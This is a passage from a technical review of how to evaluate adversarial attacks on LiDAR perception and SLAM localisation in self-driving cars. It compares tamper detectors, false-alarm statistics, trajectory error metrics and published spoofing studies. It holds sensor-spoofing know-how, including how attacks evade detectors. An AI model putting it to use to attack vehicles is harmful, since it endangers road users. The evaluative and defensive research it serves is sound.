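An attack can also fool the segmentation network used to check the scan. Gkillas and colleagues found significant weaknesses in several LiDAR segmentation networks, and an attack can affect the labels without targeting segmentation. The best evidence that attacks carry over between tasks is from segmentation to detection. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* altered scans to fool a segmentation network and then gave them to object detectors. SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A² kept 48%, 60% and 47% of their accuracy, lower than the 71%, 80% and 75% they kept under attacks aimed directly at them. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a checking network is independent because it does a different job.

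This seems to be contradicted by Xiao and colleagues, who found that attacks barely transferred between segmentation networks, even between copies of one design trained from different starting values. However, they scored transfer by how closely the second network's output matched the attacker's chosen picture, so a network that mislabelled half the street in some other way would have counted as a failed transfer. Bouras and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy, which is the more relevant measure when the second network must provide reliable labels.

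A sparse sensor may also record too few points on an object to classify it. A car 1.5 metres tall spans about 2.9 degrees at a distance of 30 metres. The 64 beams of the Velodyne HDL-64E are 0.43 degrees apart on average, so six or seven of them hit the car. A 16-beam sensor covering the same angles would hit it with only one or two, and a single row of points could equally come from a hedge. There may also be no suitable classifier for the sensor. Kumar and colleagues report no DSR for ARD-16, their 16-beam dataset, because it has no segmentation labels.

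Ordinary errors matter even on a good sensor. If the true share of dynamic points is π, the classifier misses a share m of them, and it wrongly labels a share f of the static points as dynamic, then:

DSR = (1 − m)π + f(1 − π)

Suppose m is 10% and f is 1%. On a street where 5% of the points are dynamic, the DSR is 5.5%, which is close to the true share. On an empty road where only 0.8% are dynamic, the DSR is 1.7%, and more than half of the points labelled dynamic are really static.

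Something like this may explain a result in *DSLR*. One version of the method reconstructs the background only at points labelled dynamic. On KITTI run 1, where under 1% of the points were dynamic, the SLAM path error was 33 metres with the true labels and 147 metres with the U-Net's. The differences were much smaller in most other runs, and in some the U-Net's labels gave the better result.

A constant error largely cancels out when an evaluator compares the same scan before and after an attack. With the error rates above, replacing 300 of 100,000 static points with points on a false car raises the DSR by 0.27 percentage points, which an evaluator could measure. A defender doesn't have the original scan and must compare each scan with earlier ones, in which the traffic and the classifier's errors were slightly different. If the change in DSR from one genuine scan to the next is normally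 distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a threshold that flags 1% of genuine scans would be a rise of about 1.2 percentage points. A false object would then need about 1,300 LiDAR points to have a 50% chance of being flagged.

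## Running detectors that look for tampering

Unlike quality scores and segmentation networks, a tamper detector is designed only to find altered scans. The share of altered scans it flags at a stated false alarm rate is therefore the most direct measure of stealth. Evaluators need both figures because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every scan, including the unaltered ones.

### The ROC curve

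Most detectors give each scan a suspicion score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of altered scans that the detector flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of genuine scans that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

| Threshold | Altered scans flagged | Genuine scans flagged | False alarms per hour at 10 scans per second |
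|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 1 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 3,600 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a good detector produces a curve that climbs steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are rare. In the example, 30% of the altered scans escape detection at a false alarm rate of 1%. Someone who wanted the attack to look stealthier could choose the threshold of 0.9 and report that 60% escape. Evaluators should therefore set the threshold using only genuine scans, before they run the detector on any altered ones.

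Xiao and colleagues reported the area under the curve (AUC) for their consistency check. The AUC summarises a detector's performance at all thresholds in one number. It gives equal weight to false alarm rates of 1% and 50%, although no carmaker would accept a detector that flagged half of all genuine scans. Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate, so the AUC cannot replace the detection rate at a usable threshold.

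### False alarms on the road

A sensor that records 10 scans per second produces 36,000 scans an hour. A false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. If each one made the car brake, the detector would be unusable. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

Demonstrating such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no alarm on n independent genuine scans, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. KITTI has 7,481 labelled training scans. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a rate of 0.04%, which is about 14 false alarms an hour. Supporting a claim of at most one an hour would take 108,000 scans, or three hours of driving, without an alarm. Consecutive scans are not independent, so it would take longer.

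Many papers report precision instead, which is the share of flagged items that really are false. Precision depends on how many attacks the test contains, and a test normally contains far more of them than a real drive. The false alarm rate follows from precision only if the reader knows that mix:

false alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × (altered scans / genuine scans)

### Free space inside a car

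One family of detectors uses occlusion to check whether pulses have passed through a supposedly solid object. CARLO, the detector proposed in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, applies this test to every car that an object detector reports. It divides the car's box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates

f = (cells that a pulse has passed through) / (all cells in the box)

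A real car stops most of the pulses that reach it, so much of the box is hidden behind its surface and f is low. A sparse group of false points stops only a few pulses, and f is high because the rest travel through the box to the road or a building behind it. The researchers compared real KITTI cars with 600 false ones and found no overlap between the two ranges of f, even after allowing for errors in box position.

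Tracing the pulses took about 100 milliseconds per car, which is as long as the sensor takes to record a scan. CARLO therefore starts with a quicker test that counts how many of the points in the car's direction lie behind its box. This test takes about 5 milliseconds, but points on the ground make it less reliable. CARLO uses it to decide the clear cases and traces pulses only for the rest, which cuts the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

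In the tests, the false cars stood 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle. CARLO caught about 95% of them, and on average about 5.5% of attacks still fooled the object detectors. The remaining failures came from boxes that the object detector had placed badly.

The paper reports a precision of at least 99.5% but no false alarm rate. If each test scan contained one false car, CARLO wrongly flagged about one real car in every 210 scans, or roughly 170 an hour. These real cars were all at least 40 metres away, so the researchers consider the errors harmless to the self-driving car's immediate driving.

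CARLO also rejected some of the object detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a car. This slightly improved PointPillars' average precision for moderately difficult cars, from 76.87 with no attack to 78.60 with both the attack and CARLO. But an evaluator who uses CARLO as a tamper alarm has to count the flower bed as a false alarm, because nobody altered that part of the scan.

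### Points where there should be a shadow

A real object leaves an empty region behind it in a LiDAR scan, like a shadow. For *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2021) looked for these regions by hand in 120 KITTI scans and found one for 597 of 607 objects. Their detector predicts where each object's shadow should be and checks whether that region contains points.

The program draws lines from the sensor past the edges of the object's box to get the sides of the shadow. For an object of height h whose far side is at distance d from a sensor mounted at height H, the length of the shadow is

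l = d × h / (H − h)

For example, if a sensor is 1.73 metres above the ground and the far side of a 1.5-metre-tall car is 8 metres away, the car's shadow is about 52 metres long. The program also limits the shadow's length because the sensor's range is finite.

Even genuine shadows contain a few stray points, so the program does not simply count them. It gives each point a weight:

w = 0.5^(a/α) × 0.5^(b/α)

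Here a runs from 0 next to the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, b runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α controls how quickly the weight falls. The suspicion score is the average weight, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Points near the object and the centre line count most, because stray points from the surroundings rarely appear there. The method worked best when it examined only the 20 centimetres above the ground, which left out overhanging branches and signs.

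Hau and colleagues added false cars, pedestrians and cyclists to 200 scans each, using at most 200 points per object. The tampering detector's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96. At a threshold of 0.2, it flagged 94% of the false objects and 6.9% of the genuine ones.

That false alarm rate is per object, not per scan. With one object in each scan, it would produce about 2,500 false flags an hour. With five objects, the average in the 120 scans that the researchers labelled, about 30% of genuine scans would contain at least one false flag if the errors were independent. If one in 10,000 objects on the road were fake, only about one flag in 735 would be correct.

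A second stage checks the flagged shadows for dense clusters of points, which are common behind false objects and rare behind real ones. Its accuracy was about 96%. It should remove some of the false alarms, but Hau and colleagues measured the two stages separately, so the 6.9% describes only the first. They also took the boxes from KITTI's labels instead of an object detector. Badly placed boxes caused CARLO's remaining failures, so Shadow-Catcher would probably do somewhat worse with boxes from a detector.

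### How these checks have aged

Hau and colleagues expected CARLO to do much worse with pedestrians and cyclists than with cars, because it depends on large boxes with many points. In KITTI, a car has 478 points on average, a pedestrian 206 and a cyclist 174. Their own detector handles these smaller objects, but they recommend it only up to about 10 metres, because the sensor records too few points on the ground beyond that.

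Both sets of results are probably less useful now that attack equipment has improved. The two papers assumed that an attacker could add at most 200 points, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later produced more than 6,000. Hau and colleagues acknowledged that no defence would be viable if an attacker could match the density of the sensor's own points. An evaluator can still run both detectors, but should measure their detection rates again using the number of points an attacker can now add.

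Another approach checks whether objects move plausibly. A real car that was 20 metres away in the last scan should be close to that position in the next one, and a car should not suddenly appear in the middle of an open road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, a detector that uses earlier scans to predict which objects should be present and compares them with the objects the perception system reports. For false cars, it had a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and could process 41 scans per second. Neither percentage is a false alarm rate. The researchers left attacks that continue over consecutive scans to future work, so the results may not hold for an attack that lasts several seconds.

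ADoPT (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) checks whether individual points, rather than whole objects, are consistent over time. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) note in *D-SLAMSpoof* that CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT are all designed to protect object detection, not scan matching. An attack on mapping may never produce a false car for these detectors to check, so passing all three is very weak evidence of stealth.

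### Detectors from 2025

Shadow-Catcher looks for points where there should be none. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents BBValidator, which instead looks for reported cars with hardly any points on them. The researchers found that a reflective sheet on the road can leave a gap in the scan that some object detectors report as a car. They trace this to the KITTI dataset, whose labels include 332 cars with no LiDAR points. The attack failed against PointPillars models trained on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets, which label only objects that have points.

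BBValidator counts the points inside each reported box and discards the box if the count is below a threshold. It can raise the bottom of the box to exclude points on the road. With the bottom raised by 5 centimetres and a minimum of eight points, it removed the false car in all 111 altered scans. If those scans were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured side effects by recording how BBValidator changed the average precision of PointPillars on unaltered KITTI scans. From a baseline of 77.2881, it changed by between −0.0004 and +0.0128, depending on the settings. Average precision is a poor substitute for a false alarm rate, so these small changes do not establish that BBValidator almost never discards a real car. About a tenth of the labelled cars in KITTI have ten points or fewer, and a minimum of 20 points would remove any box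 that contained only those points. Average precision may hardly change because PointPillars rarely finds such cars, or because removing wrong boxes makes up for the loss. In a separate test that combined LiDAR with a camera, higher thresholds sometimes made the LiDAR part miss real vehicles, although the camera still found them.

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks that hide a real vehicle by placing objects on or around it. The defense starts when the scan contains a group of points ahead of the autonomous car but the object detector reports nothing there. A neural network estimates the surface of the vehicle that might be hidden in the group. The defense then removes points too far from that surface and passes the cleaned scan to the detector.

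The researchers tested four published attacks at distances of 10 to 50 metres. The hidden vehicle reappeared in 88% to 95% of the altered scans, and processing took less than 0.06 seconds per scan. Each figure comes from only 60 scans, so a result of 90% has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points, and most of the differences between attacks could be due to chance. When the training data did not include the type of attack being tested, the rate was 87% to 92%. It fell to between 72% and 90% when the researchers trained the network on random groups of points instead of real attacks.

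They measured false alarms in CARLA simulations, with a car approaching harmless roadside objects at 25 kilometres per hour from about 35 metres away. The program reported a vehicle that was not there in 2.1% of scans near a bus shelter, 1.3% near a billboard, 1.1% near a barricade and none near a traffic drum. At 10 scans per second, each approach takes about 50 scans, so a rate of 2.1% means roughly one false report each time the car approaches a bus shelter. These rates apply only near such objects and do not give the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. They also come from simulated scans, while the detection rates come from KITTI, so the two do not form a point on a single ROC curve.

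Zhang and colleagues also retested older defences on two of the attacks, both using ordinary objects. Hau and colleagues' method, published a year after Shadow-Catcher, looks for unexplained shadows. It found the hidden vehicle in 83% of the scans but took 17 to 18 seconds per scan. The smoothing step that Zhu and colleagues proposed alongside AE-Morpher succeeded in only 12% and 4% of scans, because it targets objects with specially designed shapes.

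Smoothing would therefore make almost any attack with ordinary objects look stealthy. Before evaluators treat a missed attack as evidence of stealth, they should confirm that the detector catches a known attack of the same kind.

### Checks inside the localisation system

Localisation software has its own checks for errors, which are more relevant to attacks on the estimated path. Scan matching produces a fit score, which measures how well the scan lines up with the map at the estimated position. Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, rejects a position if this score falls below a threshold.

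Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard at its default threshold in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on localisation. They simulated a car waiting at a traffic light in four places and altered part of its scans. The table shows the largest position error, averaged over five trials. For the last column, the software also used the car's speed and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

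| Scene | Scan matching alone | With speed and inertial data |
|---|---|---|
| Tall buildings | 8.97 m | 7.01 m |
| Low buildings | 23.91 m | 7.08 m |
| Rural road with a cottage | 13.43 m | 12.25 m |
| Rural road with two poles | 8.70 m | 8.66 m |

With scan matching alone, the score dropped below the threshold only when the error reached these values. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 metres as enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, so the safeguard responded much too late. The score measures how well the scan fits the map at the estimated position, and an altered scan can fit well in the wrong place. A stricter threshold would trigger sooner but reject more genuine scans. Evaluators could record the score on ordinary drives and under attack and plot its ROC curve, instead of testing only the default threshold.

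Tanaka and colleagues suggest dividing each scan into parts, matching each part to the map separately and comparing the positions. This might reveal an attack that alters only one side of the street, but they did not test it. The method resembles the label consistency check by Xiao and colleagues.

Speed and inertial data can also provide a separate check. Combining them with scan matching, as in the table, reduces the error but does not raise an alarm. ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues propose, compares the motion estimated by SLAM with the motion estimated by dead reckoning, which uses only onboard motion sensors such as inertial sensors and wheel odometry (a measure of how far the wheels have turned). Altering a LiDAR scan does not affect these sensors. The program calculates

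D = w₁ × (error in direction) + w₂ × (error in speed)

The two weights add up to 1. If D exceeds a threshold, the program discards the SLAM result, uses dead reckoning until the attack ends, and then restarts SLAM.

Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold on one simulated route and tested them on others, where precision was 0.96 and recall 0.97. The corresponding false alarm rate depends on what share of the test scans were altered. If half were, the rate would be about 4%, or nearly 1,500 false alarms an hour. If one in ten were, it would be about 0.45%, or 160 an hour. They also warn that good weights are hard to find for an unfamiliar route.

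ISD-SLAM detects errors in the path rather than changes to the scan. It would miss an altered scan that leaves the path intact, and an ordinary SLAM failure could trigger it without any attack. It therefore tests whether an attack can do damage unnoticed, which is often the more useful question for a defender. Another method checks the raw laser signal for signs of interference, but most commercial sensors do not give users access to that signal.

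### Attacks that last for many scans

Even a weak detector gets many chances to catch a long attack. Suppose it flags each altered scan with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of 50 altered scans, which cover five seconds, is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

False alarms accumulate in the same way. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 genuine scans is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. A defender can reduce that chance by waiting for several flagged scans before raising an alarm. The table shows the result, assuming that scans are independent and the defender examines separate five-second stretches.

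| Flagged scans needed out of 50 | Altered stretches caught | Genuine stretches flagged | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 284 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 1.4% | 10 |
| 5 | 56.9% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

By this calculation, which assumes that detection results are independent from scan to scan, a detector that misses 90% of altered scans could still catch most five-second attacks with about ten false alarms an hour. That assumption rarely holds, because consecutive scans show nearly the same street from nearly the same position, and a false car usually keeps its shape from one scan to the next. If the detector misses it once, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

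In the extreme case, the detector catches 10% of attacks in every scan and never catches the other 90%. An attack lasting 50 scans then has the same 10% chance of being caught as an attack lasting one. If the detector's result changes only once a second, a five-second attack gives it five independent chances of detection, and the probability of catching the attack is 41%.

False alarms also cluster. Shadow-Catcher's came mainly from larger objects behind the one it was checking, and these can stay in that position for seconds. If false alarms came in runs of 20 scans, 360 flagged scans an hour would cause only 18 interruptions. However, each run would exceed a limit of five flagged scans out of 50, so waiting for more flags would prevent few of those interruptions.

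Evaluators should therefore measure detection over complete attacks instead of calculating it from single scans. They can run the detector on continuous recordings and report the share of attacks it catches, how long it takes to catch them and the number of separate false alarms per hour of driving without attacks. The number of independent attacks matters more than the number of scans, because 1,000 scans of the same fake car may provide little more evidence than a few.

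### What the attacker knew about the detector

A detection rate also depends on whether the attack's designers took the tampering detector into account. Kobayashi and colleagues tested BBValidator on attacks they had designed to fool object detectors, and Zhang and colleagues used attacks from earlier papers. Such tests may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the tampering detector, as happened with the blurring check that Xiao and colleagues tested on photographs.

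Two of the older papers did test informed attackers. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* gave the attacker full knowledge of CARLO's procedure, and CARLO still stopped the attack. Hau and colleagues tested the second stage of Shadow-Catcher against an attacker who knew how it made its decisions, and it worked until the attacker could add about 200 points. Both results are encouraging, but in each case the detector's own developers designed the attack, and a different attacker might have done better.

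A report should state whether the attacker knew that the detector existed, how it worked and what threshold it used. If the attack was designed with access to one detector, a low detection rate shows stealth only against that detector. The evaluator should then also run at least one detector that played no part in the attack's design, set to the same false alarm rate.

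## Measuring the effect on perception and mapping

An undetected attack is harmless if it doesn't change how the driving software behaves. Evaluators usually measure the effect by comparing a standard accuracy score on genuine and altered scans. Researchers designed these scores to compare software on ordinary data, so a score may barely change even when an attack hides a pedestrian the vehicle must avoid.

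### Missed objects and wrong labels

To calculate an object detector's average precision (AP), an evaluator ranks the boxes it reports from most to least confident and counts a box as correct if it overlaps a real object by more than a set amount. Going down the ranking, the evaluator records the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes of object. The effect of an attack is then:

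mAP ratio = mAP on altered scans / mAP on clean scans

The ratio of mAP under attack to mAP on clean scans is 1 if the attack had no effect and 0 if the detector finds nothing. A detector that falls from 80 to 40 mAP and one that falls from 40 to 20 both have a ratio of 0.5, so evaluators should also report both mAP values.

The ratio also averages over every object in the test. If each scan contains five cars and the attack always hides the one directly ahead, the ratio might still be about 0.8. For an attack on a particular object, a more informative measure is how often the detector misses that object in scans where it found it before the attack. For attacks that create false objects, evaluators can count the false boxes per scan, because a false box with low confidence comes late in the ranking and hardly affects AP.

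For segmentation, evaluators can measure the effect as the relative loss in mean intersection over union (mean IoU), calculated against the true labels:

relative loss = 1 − (mean IoU on altered scans / mean IoU on clean scans)

Mean IoU gives every class equal weight, which limits how much an attack on one class can change it. Suppose 13 classes all start at 60% and the network then misses every pedestrian. If the other classes stay the same, the mean IoU falls to 55.4%, a relative loss of only 8%. Evaluators should therefore report each class separately. They should also report the clean score, because relative loss depends on it. The large relative losses that Bouras and colleagues found for CENet started from a mean IoU of 9.2%.

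### One missed scan or a lost track

Researchers usually score single-object trackers on success and precision. Success is the average overlap between the tracker's box and the true box. Precision has a different meaning here than in detection, and depends on the distance between the centres of the two boxes. In a common version:

success = (1/T) Σ IoUₜ

precision = (1/T) Σ max(0, 1 − dₜ/2)

T is the number of scans, IoUₜ is the volume that the two boxes share in scan t divided by the total volume they cover, and dₜ is the distance between their centres in metres. The relative loss is the drop in either score divided by that score's value on clean scans. A box 3 metres from the object and one 30 metres away both add nothing to precision, so precision does not measure how far a lost tracker is from the object.

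Neither score depends on the order of the failures. Suppose a tracker follows a car perfectly through 80 of 100 scans and misses it completely in the other 20. Success is 0.8 whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At ten scans per second, an isolated miss lasts a tenth of a second, and a vehicle travelling at 54 kilometres per hour covers 1.5 metres in that time. Twenty consecutive misses last two seconds, and the vehicle covers 30 metres.

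Driving software can often keep tracking an object through one missed detection by predicting its position from its earlier movement. If the software loses the track, it also loses its estimate of the object's speed and has to find the object again. Many single-object trackers search only near their last box, so one bad scan can make them lose the object permanently. An evaluation of either should therefore include the longest run of missed scans and the recovery time.

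### Error in the estimated path

Localisation software estimates a series of poses, each consisting of a position and a direction. *A Group Theoretic Metric for Robot State Estimation Leveraging Chebyshev Interpolation* (2024) gives the formulas for two standard measures. Absolute Trajectory Error (ATE) describes the accuracy of the whole path, and Relative Pose Error (RPE) describes the accuracy of movements over short stretches:

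ATE = √[ (1/N) Σ ‖trans(Qᵢ⁻¹ S Pᵢ)‖² ]

RPE = √[ (1/(N − Δ)) Σ ‖trans((Qᵢ⁻¹ Qᵢ₊Δ)⁻¹ (Pᵢ⁻¹ Pᵢ₊Δ))‖² ]

Qᵢ is the true pose at scan i, Pᵢ is the estimated one, and N is the number of poses. "Trans" keeps only the position part of the result. S is the rotation and shift that align the two paths, and Δ is the length of a stretch, measured in scans. Many papers call the ATE the absolute pose error (APE). *Visual SLAM with DEM Anchoring for Lunar Surface Navigation* (2026) mentions that the ATE is sometimes divided by the path length to compare drives of different lengths.

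The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a car drives 1,000 metres in a straight line and records a scan every metre. After 100 metres, the software gets the car's direction wrong by 2 degrees, but it measures every later movement perfectly. The estimated path then drifts sideways by 3.5 metres for every 100 metres driven and ends 31 metres from the true one. The table compares this case with one where the software makes an independent error of about 10 centimetres in every position after the first.

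| | ATE, aligned at the start | ATE, best fit over the whole path | RPE over 10 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2-degree error in direction | 17.2 m | 0.54 m | 0.02 m |
| 10 cm error in every position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.14 m |

The RPE for the error in direction is tiny because only nine of the 991 ten-metre stretches contain any error in position. *Overlap Displacement Error* similarly warns that a system that measures 99% of movements perfectly can still have a very large ATE after one severe mistake in direction. *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM* (2019) notes that absolute and relative errors usually correlate strongly. A large ATE with a small RPE therefore suggests a few isolated mistakes rather than steady drift.

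The alignment changes the ATE by a factor of about 30 in this example. *Filter Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for the widely used robot software ROS, uses the alignment that minimizes the error. This rotates the estimated path towards the true one and cancels most of the error. A moving car can't make this correction because it doesn't know its true path. To measure the danger from an attack, evaluators should align the paths using only the stretch before the attack begins.

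The ATE also gives extra weight to large errors because it squares them, and *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (2022) criticises its sensitivity to outliers. For an attack, though, the outliers may be what matters. Plotting the error along the route can show whether a high ATE comes from one short failure or from a path that is wrong throughout.

### Why a single drive proves little

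An object detector can process each scan separately, whereas a localisation system builds each estimate on the previous one. Tanaka and colleagues explain how this makes errors persist in the normal distributions transform (NDT), a scan-matching method. NDT divides the map into cells and describes the points in each cell with a normal distribution. It then starts from the previous estimate of the car's position and moves the new scan to where its points best fit these distributions. If that estimate is badly wrong, NDT compares the scan with the wrong part of the map and may not recover even after the attack stops.

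The measured effect therefore depends on when the recording ends. If the drive in the example had ended after 200 metres, the ATE with the paths aligned at the start would have been 1.4 metres instead of 17.2.

Other parts of the system can correct the errors an attack causes. Loop closures may have done so in the sequences where SLACK had no effect. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed six regions from scans in the Autoware driving system. The position error reached 0.28 metres and later 0.5 metres, but satellite navigation gradually brought the estimate back to the correct path after the car had left the area. An evaluation should state which of these corrections were running and whether the route allowed them to take effect.

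Some localisation software fails even without an attack. Lao and colleagues used KITTI recordings to test three neural networks that align pairs of scans, counting an alignment as successful if it was within 0.3 metres and 0.5 degrees of the true one. On unaltered scans, GeoTransformer succeeded for 94.4% of pairs, D3Feat for 72.9% and HRegNet for 66.3%. On the researchers' own vehicle, which had a 16-beam sensor, HRegNet's estimated path was already badly distorted before the attack. An evaluator who measured only the attacked drive would attribute all of that error to the attack.

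Results can also vary widely between runs. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested how false points from a mirror beside the route affect three SLAM systems. They simulated each condition 20 times and compared the estimated path with one from a drive without the mirror. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the APE in metres.

| System | No mirror | Mirror at a random place | Mirror at a chosen place |
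|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.29 | 3.31 ± 0.05 |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.24 | 2.29 ± 0.02 |
| GLIM | 0.21 ± 0.15 | 0.55 ± 0.74 | 2.90 ± 0.14 |

With a randomly placed mirror, the standard deviation of GLIM's error was larger than the mean, so a single run could have suggested either a harmless mirror or a serious attack. ROS's definition of the ATE includes an average over repeated runs. Evaluators should also report the spread and the number of runs in which the software lost track of its position. Those runs may produce no usable path, and leaving them out would make the attack look weaker.

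Error ratios can mislead when the unattacked error is small. Nagata and colleagues report that the chosen mirror placement increased the error by a factor of 25.6 on average. That average depends heavily on KISS-ICP, whose error rose by a factor of about 52 because it was only 6 centimetres without the mirror. The factors for FAST-LIO2 and GLIM were 12 and 14. The increase in metres is easier to interpret, and was between 2 and 3.3 metres for all three systems.

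The randomly placed mirror also partly serves as a random change of equal size, and the chosen placement did about six times as much damage. However, the researchers chose that placement to maximise the share of points the mirror hid or added, so some of the sixfold difference may come from changing more points rather than changing them more effectively.

Lao and colleagues hid the same number of equally large regions, chosen by their importance to the network or at random. Hiding the most important regions generally did the most damage. With HRegNet, hiding the least important regions unexpectedly improved the success rate, which suggests that small differences in this network's results mean little.

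### What studies of localisation measured

*Adversarial Scan Attack against Scan Matching Algorithm for Pose Estimation* (Yoshida, Hojo and Fujino, 2022) describes an early test in a simulated corridor. A robot with a two-dimensional LiDAR moved 4.61 metres and recorded 13 scans of 120 ranges each. The attack was designed to make the robot appear to have moved half as far. The estimated distance was 2.33 metres with iterative closest point (ICP) and 2.34 metres with NDT.

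The result shows that an attacker can control the error closely under ideal conditions. The simulated attacker could predict every scan and change any range within a wide sector, and the robot never returned to a place where loop closure could correct the error. When the attacker could change only one side of the scan, NDT still produced the intended error for a single movement, but ICP produced a smaller error. Starting from accurate wheel or motion data helped NDT when the altered sector was narrow, but did not help ICP.

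Tanaka and colleagues used a more realistic driving simulator and a three-dimensional sensor, and found that changing very few points caused large errors. Before matching, the software merged all the points in each 3-metre cube, which left about 300 to 600 points per scan. On the rural road with a cottage, the attack caused the 13.4-metre error by changing only five of the 305 remaining points, so a 2% limit on changed points would have allowed it.

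The timing was less realistic, because the largest error, 23.9 metres, would take about four minutes to build up while the car waited at a traffic light. The error closely followed the distance that the false surface had moved, and the surface moved at only 10 centimetres per second. The spread between trials was mostly small, which shows that the result is repeatable in those scenes. But there were only five trials per scene, all in the same simulator, so they don't show that it would occur elsewhere.

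The surroundings have a strong influence on the outcome. *SLAMSpoof* measures this with a Scan Matching Vulnerability Score, which estimates how much each point helps to fix the vehicle's position in the direction where the match is weakest. The program divides the scan into 72 sectors of 5 degrees and calculates:

score = Σ sₖ (8 − dₖ)

Here sₖ is the total importance of the points in sector k, and dₖ is the number of sectors between sector k and the most important sector. Important points far from the most important sector lower the score, because a single attack device could not reach them all. In one example, a place surrounded by buildings scored −9,975 and an open area scored −20.

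The researchers simulated 16 positions for the attack device, with 10 runs each. The table shows the mean APE in metres when the attack added a false wall.

| Score | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10,000 to −6,000 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| −6,000 to −3,000 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| −3,000 to −1,000 | 7.73 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Above −1,000 | 16.74 | 4.09 | 2.95 |

The score identifies the most vulnerable places for all three systems. The paper states that errors stayed low for every system and attack where the score was below −1,000, but KISS-ICP had an error of 7.73 metres in that range. Even in the highest group, the damage to hdl_localization varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 5.13 metres, well above the mean. The paper's table also has no row for unattacked drives, so some of the errors of 0.3 to 0.4 metres may be normal for that system.

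Nagata and colleagues cite *Prepared for the Worst* (2025), a worst-case analysis of ICP by Zhang, Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot, as further evidence that the geometry of a place affects the stability of matching. But their *D-SLAMSpoof* results suggest that rich surroundings offer limited protection. They simulated attacks from 100 positions on each of three courses with many buildings and other structures, and counted an attack as successful if the APE reached 3 metres. On average, a stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of trials and a moving false surface in 87.2%. The comparison shows that the moving surface is the stronger attack, but it does not include a random change of equal size.

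In physical tests on a small ground vehicle, *SLAMSpoof* reports position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres when the attack removed points and 2.8 to 4.8 metres when it added them. Adding points had generally been more damaging in the simulations, but the real equipment could add points to only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers. *SLAMSpoof* measures error as the distance from each estimated position to the nearest point on the normal path, which misses errors along the road. If a car's estimated position were 5 metres too far ahead in the same lane, the measured error would be almost zero.

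The *MirrorDrift* test used an electric wheelchair with a newer sensor that checks whether returning pulses are its own. A mirror reflects the sensor's own pulses, so this protection did not help. The errors were 3.46 metres for FAST-LIO2, 4.77 for GLIM and 6.03 for KISS-ICP, all larger than in the simulation. Nagata and colleagues do not report the spread of these figures or a result for a randomly placed mirror outdoors.

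In Lao and colleagues' road test, hiding a single region behind light-absorbing cloth raised GeoTransformer's error on one pair of scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres. They had deliberately chosen vulnerable scans, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

Most of these studies did not test whether anyone would notice the attack.

| Study | Test of stealth |
|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | None; the attack had a limit on which angles it could change |
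| *SLAMSpoof* | None |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Autoware's threshold for the match score |
| Lao and colleagues | None, although the paper calls the attack stealthy |
| Nagata and colleagues, *D-SLAMSpoof* | Their own comparison with motion sensors |
| Nagata and colleagues, *MirrorDrift* | None |

*MirrorDrift* reports a Chamfer distance of 0.028 between a simulated scan and a real scan of the same mirror, which shows that the simulation is accurate but doesn't measure how subtle the attack is. Lao and colleagues acknowledge that cameras can see the cloth and that hiding too many regions would be "too noticeable". In the corridor test, the attack distorted the finished map so much that a false side wall appeared, which a person checking the map might well spot.

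### From metres of error to an accident

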